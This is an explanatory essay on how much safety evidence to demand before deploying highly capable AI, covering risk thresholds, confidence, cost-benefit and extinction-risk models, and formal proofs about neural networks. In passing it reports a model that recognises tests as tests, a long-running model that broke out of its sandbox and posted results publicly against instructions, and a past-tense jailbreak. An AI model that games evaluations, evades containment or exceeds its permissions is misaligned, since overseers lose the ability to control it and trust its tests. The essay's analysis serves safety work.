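# What level of assurance to demand before deploying a highly capable AI system

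## What has to be shown before deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. It is internal when the developer's own staff use the system, and external when customers or the public do. Developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*), so the decision to deploy can come well before any public release.

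Before a highly capable AI system is deployed, somebody has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have made this kind of decision for decades. It now arises for general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, because some of its uses fit the usual definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, applies that definition to general-purpose AI only in some deployments. The same model needs little evidence behind it if it drafts greeting cards but a great deal if it controls a hospital's network.

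The decision-maker wants assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a stated safety claim is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance similarly, as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. There is no assurance if a developer feels confident without grounds, or if a system is safe but nobody has grounds for saying so.

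### The four parts of a safety claim

The claim that a system is safe is too vague to support or refute. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that software is dependable only with respect to particular properties, so a claim of dependability must state the property, the assumptions about the environment and the level of dependability. A usable safety claim about an AI system must similarly specify a harm, a tolerable probability of that harm, a setting of use, and the confidence that the claim holds.

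In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer whose model is open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected abuse to staff. The developer argues that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also ask the developer to explain how confident it is in each step of the argument.

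Tolerable risk is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. It needs a unit, such as per task or per year. For a system that does billions of tasks a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per task would allow millions of harms a year, far more than a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year would.

The setting of use covers who can reach the system, what tools and permissions it has, and its operational profile, the mix of inputs and situations it meets in real use. If the setting changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. The National Research Council gives the example of guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. When engineers reused it on Ariane 5, the assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

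Confidence is the probability that a claim is true, which is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim. In the statement "the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,000, and we are 95% sure of that", the 1 in 1,000 describes the system's behaviour and the 95% describes the assessors' knowledge. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the standard terms "aleatory uncertainty" for uncertainty about how the system will behave on a given occasion and "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty about whether the assessment is right. Further testing can raise confidence without changing the system. By the paper's figures, 4,602 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests match real use and the testers notice every failure.

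The missing 5% in the example matters more than it looks. If the claim is false, the statement gives no hint of how false: the true chance of harm might be 1 in 900, or harm might be certain. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case that fits such a statement. Write *y* for the bound (0.001) and *x* for the doubt (0.05). The worst case gives probability 1 − *x* to a failure rate of exactly *y*, and probability *x* to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then at most

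(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

which comes to 0.05095, or about 1 in 20. Tightening the claim to 1 in a million at the same 95% confidence barely helps, because the result is still 5%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% and leaving the claim at 1 in 1,000 brings it down to about 1 in 500. A system that misses its target will seldom fail every time, so the formula usually overstates the danger. But it takes further evidence to rule out the bad case, and anyone who quotes the 1 in 1,000 on its own has skipped that step.

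Even careful regulators have left the fourth part unspecified. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software of its main protection system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that the plant as a whole would still meet its requirements at 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. It was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

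Some claims include no tolerable probability, so confidence in the claim has to reflect all the doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming safety arguments, gives the example of claiming that a system has no faults and then estimating the probability that this is true.

### Misuse, misaligned conduct and accident

The evidence for a safety claim has to suit the way the harm could come about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, misalignment and mistakes. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for instance to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving answers that pass human checking although it knows they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly"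 very broadly. Mistakes are ordinary accidents, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Evidence about one system is not enough to assess these risks, so a claim about deploying that system has to exclude them.

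Engineers have the best tools for preventing accidents, and Shah and colleagues expect ordinary practices such as testing to reduce them drastically. Misuse is harder to measure because attackers search for inputs that work, and may repeatedly trigger a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. Misalignment is hard to test for because a model may behave differently under test than in use. OpenAI found in 2026 that its model GPT-5.2 labelled some traditional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time, against 5.4% for real traffic. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only during tests. The categories also overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

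### Why ordinary engineering evidence transfers poorly

Engineers can certify a bridge or a pump by reasoning from the parts to the whole, because somebody designed each part for a purpose. A modern AI model instead picks up its behaviour from data, through a training process that developers set up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that the training objective captures only part of what the developer wants. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of February 2026, computer scientists could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid specific harmful behaviours.

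Testing also provides less assurance for software than for physical objects. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, and this continuity lets engineers infer a lot from a few trials. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that software has no such continuity. In a striking example from language models, researchers got past a model's safety training merely by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

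Risk standards start from a product's intended purpose, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific standards were written when each system had a narrow job. A general-purpose system has no fixed list of uses, and methods for anticipating its misuse are still immature, so its operational profile is partly unknown until people start using it.

Developers can narrow that gap by testing a new model on conversations people had with an earlier one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last reply from past conversations and having the candidate model write a new one. For the undesired behaviours that OpenAI tracked, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates seen after release, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. This is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence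 about rare ones, since OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People may also use a more capable model differently from the old one.

Engineers rely heavily on the service record of earlier products, but for AI that record can mislead because a new model may also differ in kind from the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on the internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a barrier in their sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them, but the new one often kept trying. In one evaluation it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results to a public code repository, although its instructions allowed posting only to an internal channel. OpenAI's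 existing pre-deployment tests had not captured such failures. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and later restored limited use.

Shah and colleagues base their own approach on a milder assumption, that general capabilities do not jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually. This may well be right, and developers could then learn from each model in turn. But the OpenAI episode suggests that a steady gain in one ability, persistence, can still lead to failures that the previous generation's tests were not designed to catch.

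### The example agent

All of this matters more at scale. For example, a hypothetical AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) might carry out 10 million tasks a day, or about 3.65 billion a year. It could cause severe harm in a single task, such as by shutting down a hospital's computers.

| Chance of severe harm per task | Expected number of severe harms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 a day |
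| 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 100 days |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 every 274 years |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable for many machines but would be catastrophic for a highly capable AI system. A fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million tasks, but it would occur about once a day in a system that handles 10 million tasks a day.

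A complete claim about the example agent might be that, with its present users, tools and permissions, the probability of at least one severe harm in a year is below 1 in 100, and that the assessors are 95% confident of this. The 1 in 100 threshold is arbitrary. If tasks fail independently, meeting it requires a chance of severe harm per task below about 1 in 360 billion. Independence is an optimistic assumption because every task runs on the same model, so one flaw, or one trick that spreads among attackers, can produce many harms in the same week.

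### Five kinds of evidence and two questions about each

A decision-maker could ask for any of five kinds of evidence to support such a claim:

- A mathematical proof shows, from a formal description of the system and its surroundings, that a precisely defined harm cannot happen.
- A statistical bound turns the number of failures in a set of representative tests into an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence.
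- A red-team failure rate is the share of attempts that succeed when a red team, meaning people or programs that deliberately try to make a system fail before deployment, goes to work on it.
- An expert probability estimate comes out of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

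These kinds of assurance overlap, since a safety case can draw on all the others. Whichever kind a developer offers, a reviewer can look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if correct, would undermine part of a safety case. One such doubt is that the model recognised the tests as tests, which would undermine a statistical bound just as badly.

Defeaters are doubts that someone has stated, whereas unknown unknowns are dangers, or errors in the argument, that nobody involved has thought of. Each kind of evidence has to be assessed for how far it covers these unknowns. Ziosi and colleagues say that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. OpenAI similarly concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour.

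The other question is who has to supply the evidence. Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if it is insufficient. For Buhl and colleagues, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden on the developer. The developer also has the information. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this never reaches outsiders. But the developer also loses time and market share with every delay, which is a reason to have somebody else check its work.

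The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the burden of proof counts as met. In a four-part claim, it is the minimum level of confidence. A regulator that requires 99% confidence will refuse deployment if the evidence supports only 95%, even if the system would never have harmed anyone.

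## How much risk is tolerable

No test of an AI system can determine how much risk people should accept from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators in older industries chose a tolerable level. Some started from risks that people already accept, such as those of driving or of a competing technology. American nuclear regulators, for example, compared reactors with coal. Most regulators appear to have copied figures from other industries or countries, and few weighed costs against benefits systematically.

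### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain what this means for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet flies

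1,000 × 30 × 3,300 ≈ 10⁸ hours

and 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1. The chance of at least one such failure in the fleet's whole life is therefore about 1 in 10. Littlewood and Strigini thought this a reasonable requirement because the system in question is probably one of many critical systems on the aircraft. With 100 of them, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures. They also note that the figure excluded software faults, which is a reason for caution about borrowing it for AI.

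British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. In between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator must therefore adopt even a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth. Critics call the principle vague and say that it stifles innovation. *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025) reports that AI companies' demand for electricity is also creating political pressure on regulators to reconsider the American version, "as low as reasonably achievable".

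According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal that AI developers should have to show their systems are safe, American nuclear regulators require the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. Reactor designers must also show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

Regulators differ widely on how much risk of a large accident is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Limits can also tighten without matching progress in checking whether systems meet them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the whole protection system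 of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10 million, whereas the one for a newer British design had to fail a hundred times less often. They would rather see regulators openly adopt a looser limit, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than see engineers stretch the evidence to fit a strict one.

### Numbers proposed for AI

*Affirmative safety* gives purely illustrative risk limits: 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The table that lists them gives no period, so a reader cannot tell whether the limits apply to a year, a model or a company's whole existence.

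Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants a much stricter limit. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asks AI companies to prove they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". An interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), justifies this limit by arguing that if people accept a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept only a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of extinction.

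This argument is less exact than it sounds. Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage, but his step from meltdown to extinction is lenient. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people and the tolerable probability should shrink in proportion to the deaths, the limit for an event that kills 8 billion people would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year. Russell's number is best taken as a rough upper bound on the risk a society would accept if it treated AI like any other dangerous industry.

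The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives as an example a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors (reported in Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A company at this cap would run a risk of about 11% over a year, more than ten million times Russell's limit, and three such companies would together run about 30%.

The project's forecast explains much of the gap. In its worked example, the chance of irreversibly losing control is 75% if developers go at full speed through the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan calculates that the last model in that period would carry about 57 times the risk the cap allows, unless safety research made it safer. So although no nuclear regulator would consider a 1% cap, it would drastically restrict the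 race the project expects.

Other researchers state limits as expected harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage if it does, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number.

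Most limits in use for AI are therefore capability thresholds, which set the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards but don't specify a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

### Weighing benefit against loss

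A fixed limit takes no account of what deployment would achieve. Suppose that deploying a safe system gains *B*, that deploying an unsafe one loses *L*, and that holding the system back gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the decision-maker's confidence that the system is safe, deployment has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

When *L* equals *B*, any confidence above 50% is enough. When *L* is 99 times *B*, the decision-maker needs more than 99%, and when it is a million times *B*, more than 99.9999%.

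The highest tolerable chance of disaster is *B*/(*L* + *B*), where *L* is the loss from disaster and *B* is the benefit of safe use, so every fixed limit implies a ratio of loss to benefit. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is right if losing control would be about 100 million times as bad as a year of safe use would be good. Anyone who finds that limit too strict has to argue that the loss would be smaller or the benefit larger.

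The chance of disaster has to include any risk that the safety claim allows. Suppose that *L* is 99 times *B*, so the assessors can tolerate a 1% chance of disaster, and the claim is that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. Under the worst-case formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, *x* + *y* − *xy*, they need about 99.1% confidence in the claim, because the 1 in 1,000 it allows counts towards the 1%.

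Fixed limits still have an advantage over case-by-case weighing. Companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have found it, and Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance prevents this. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. But a company may then be tempted to understate the risk instead, which it can do when there is little accident data to contradict its estimate. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping developers choose capability thresholds.

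That seems right while the estimates are so poor, but it lets a developer ignore an inconvenient estimate. The British two-limit system would partly fix this. Regulators could set a maximum level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and allow costs and benefits to be weighed only below it.

### When the loss is extinction

The rule is hardest to apply when *L* is human extinction, because the answer depends on how one values wealth, longer lives and people not yet born. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, explored this with models of economic growth. In the simplest, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

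A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual economic estimates, or roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. If another year of AI brings 10% growth at a 1% risk, it is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to what they consume, so the multiple eventually reaches 10 and society should stop using AI.

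How soon that happens depends on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the multiple rises slowly. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper bound. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the break-even multiple drops to five, which is below today's six, so society should not use the AI at all.

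A second model has a single gamble at the start, and its cut-off is another form of the *L*/(*L* + *B*) rule, where *L* is the value of the future without AI and *L* + *B* is its value if the AI works. Jones assumed that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and calculated the highest extinction risk worth taking with and without a halving of death rates.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
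|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, whereas the value of extra wealth soon levels off. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises the cut-off only to about 7%. Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cut-off. If AI brings only wealth, the cut-off falls towards zero, because the gamble puts so many future lives at stake. If AI also halves death rates, the cut-off rises above 90%, because all those future people would live longer too. Jones concedes that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

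Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future people out and asks what would be best for those now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. For a probability *x* that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy if

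(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. In terms of the rule, *L* is 40 years and *L* + *B* is 1,400, so 3% confidence in safety would be enough. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize: if success meant 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off would drop to 33%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of humanity should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the focus on existing people was meant as one part of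 a more plausible moral view, not as a complete one.

This reply answers the point about future generations but not the one about consent. The formula adds up gains and losses as if one person bore them all, yet Bostrom's paper acknowledges that the best launch date is earlier for the old and sick than for the young and healthy. The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept even more. The cut-offs range from zero to 97%, and the inputs that matter most are moral judgements, which a developer's safety team has no special authority to make.

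### The cost of waiting

So far, holding a system back has cost nothing and lasted for ever. Usually a developer can deploy later, after more safety work. Suppose that a delay costs *D* in lost benefits and raises the probability that the system is safe from *p*₀ to *p*₁. For a developer who would otherwise deploy now, waiting pays if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*L* + *B*) > *D*

When *L* is 99 times *B*, one extra percentage point of safety is worth as much as the entire benefit of deployment. At that ratio, delaying a commercial deployment is nearly always worthwhile, provided that the extra time makes the system safer.

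Delay does more harm if, as Bostrom assumes, AI would save everyone who lives to see it. Bostrom's models use a constant death rate, which comes to 2.5% a year for people with 40 years left. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everybody. A year from now only 97.5% of today's population would be alive to benefit, so waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. But this death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population in a year. At that rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would justify the wait.

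Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study the real thing. In many of the models, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If safety tests are informative, the best plan is to let their results determine when to launch. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion, partly because a pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by leaving a stockpile of computing power that later causes a sudden jump in capability.

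Gan examines a pause with a deadline of 12 months on top of the 18 months that full-speed development would take, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. At the rate of safety progress fitted to the project's judgements, bringing the final model under the 1% monthly cap would take at least 17 months of only safety research. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer could do the safety research first and then repeat the normal development path with a smaller share of its chips. Even if safety research progresses more slowly, at a rate just fast enough for this plan to meet the deadline and the cap, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The weak point of the analysis is the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured.

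### Marginal risk

Some developers count only their system's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what is already possible. This is sensible for dangers that exist without AI. Criminals already break into computer networks, for example, so blocking a new model would prevent only a small part of all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk in such cases, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

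The difficulty is choosing the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues complain that the term is widely but inconsistently used. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is set relative to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI takes into account what other developers do. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. Suppose that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% without AI, and that ten models are released in turn, each adding 0.1 percentage points. If the limit is 0.2 points above the risk with already available models, every model passes, even though together they double the chance of an attack. With a no-AI baseline, the third model would fail.

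Rivals' planned releases make the problem worse. If two companies are about to release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of an AI race, reaches a similar result for a different reason. In the model, a catastrophe that would hit all competitors equally, whoever caused it, doesn't affect any competitor's decision about when to deploy, however severe it would be.

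The argument from rivals has some force. If an equivalent system is already freely available, refusing to deploy another one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. Holding back does delay the capability's arrival if the equivalent is still months away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to release AI that anyone can download, also counts the harm of delay to defenders, who may have to wait for a substitute too.

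None of this justifies a risk of losing control. Those risks add up across companies. If two companies' systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. For misuse, a fixed no-AI baseline shared by all companies, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, would prevent each release from raising the baseline for the next. It would also hold back some systems whose absence makes little difference, but that is acceptable if the alternative is a baseline that keeps rising.

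### A limit for the example agent

The *L*/(*L* + *B*) rule gives a rationale for the example agent's limit, a 1% chance of severe harm in a year: this is the break-even point if a severe harm would cost 99 times what a year of safe work is worth. Spread over 3.65 billion tasks a year, it allows a chance per task of

0.01 / 3.65 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²

By the same sum, Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year would require 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

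Copying the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would give a much weaker limit. If each task takes six minutes, the agent works 365 million hours a year, over a hundred times as many as the 1,000 aircraft fly. At that rate, it would cause a severe harm about every 2.7 years. The per-task limit also has to get stricter as use grows.

The yearly allowance of 0.01 covers all kinds of severe harm together, so the limit for each kind must be stricter. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later set a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If a regulator split the agent's allowance equally among misuse, misalignment and accidents, each would get about 9 × 10⁻¹³ per task, far below what ordinary testing can confirm.

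## Mathematical proof of safety

If a mathematical proof shows that a system cannot do some harmful thing on any input, the result holds whether the system runs ten times or 3.65 billion times a year. This makes proof appealing to anyone who must meet a limit of about 1 in 360 billion per task.

Proofs also combine better than probabilities. *AI for software engineering* (2025) gives the example of a program with a thousand modules that are each 99.9% likely to be correct. If their faults are independent, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being correct. If every module is proved correct instead, the whole program is too, as long as each module guarantees what the others assume about it.

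### What a formal proof consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. The proof starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and the relevant parts of its environment. A specification states the property in an unambiguous formal language. The proof then derives the specification from the model in steps small enough for a computer program to check.

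A proof guarantees only what its specification states. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) distinguishes proofs that a program never hits a run-time error, such as reading outside its memory, from proofs that it computes the right result. For example, the software in a door lock could be provably free of run-time errors and still unlock the door for every key.

The program that checks a proof can be very small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts it at a few hundred lines of code. Nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof, because a sound checker rejects any wrong step.

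Writing the proofs used to take a great deal of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. The program has 8,700 lines of code, and its main proofs run to 165,000 lines. When the developers later added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

### A provable bound on a small network

Suppose a neural network sets the speed of a pump from two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One of its two hidden units computes *a* − *b* and the other computes *b* − *a*, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The pump speed is the sum of the two outputs, and the specification is that it never exceeds 1.5.

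A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Neither can output more than 1, so the speed is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the specification. An exact method considers each case. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit outputs zero and the speed is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first unit outputs zero and the speed is *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. The speed therefore never exceeds 1, and this proof covers infinitely many pairs of readings, which no series of tests could do.

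There may be too many cases to check one by one. Each unit is either active or not, so a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Two units give 4, but 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools rule out many combinations at once, and this example doesn't show that every method must take so long. Still, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same choice as in the pump example, between exact verifiers that do not scale and scalable ones that analyze a simplified version of the network.

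Language models have too many possible inputs to list. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length, and that a verifier without information about how the model works may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts that are 20 pieces long. Researchers can now certify some of what happens inside small language models. The method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at the scale of BERT, a model from 2018, but its certificates cover only a limited neighbourhood around a given input.

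### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, which have the same basic design as language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers examined the inside of one network and found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They confirmed that the others worked the same way, then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

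| What the proof does | Computer operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Uses the network's general structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the full explanation of how it works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one. It works because a network of this kind that gives the right answer on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in them, must also give the right answer on the full list. The saving grows as the list gets longer. By the paper's formulas, adding a fifth number would multiply the computation by about 80 for the exhaustive proof but by only about 1.6 for the middle one.

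The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced three of the network's components with simpler approximations. The actual errors were small and mostly did not build up. But nobody could explain why they didn't, so the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. A large model has far more places where errors could build up.

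These results also fall far short of a safety claim. They concern average accuracy on a toy task. The guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 1 failure in 20, though the networks failed only about 8 times in 10,000. The example agent is allowed only about 1 severe harm in 360 billion tasks.

Later work has addressed harder toy problems. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to a common type of network layer that the first study left out. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that researchers have written the proofs by hand. AI may well take over writing them, but it would still need an explanation of the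 model good enough to base a proof on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by checking an AI system's outputs instead of the network that produces them. In their "guaranteed safe AI" approach, a world model predicts how the outputs would affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. They grade possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

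| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data, which nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Formal rules that people have audited part by part |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

The example agent would have to submit each proposed action to the verifier, which would allow the action only if the predicted risk were low enough. Monitors would compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. The developer could also deploy the agent for short periods and verify it again each time, so that each proof had to cover a shorter period.

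Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose using AI to discover useful knowledge and then turn it into ordinary software with a proof that it is safe. The most powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Computer chips would run only programs with a valid proof, which would also stop people from misusing AI that anyone can download.

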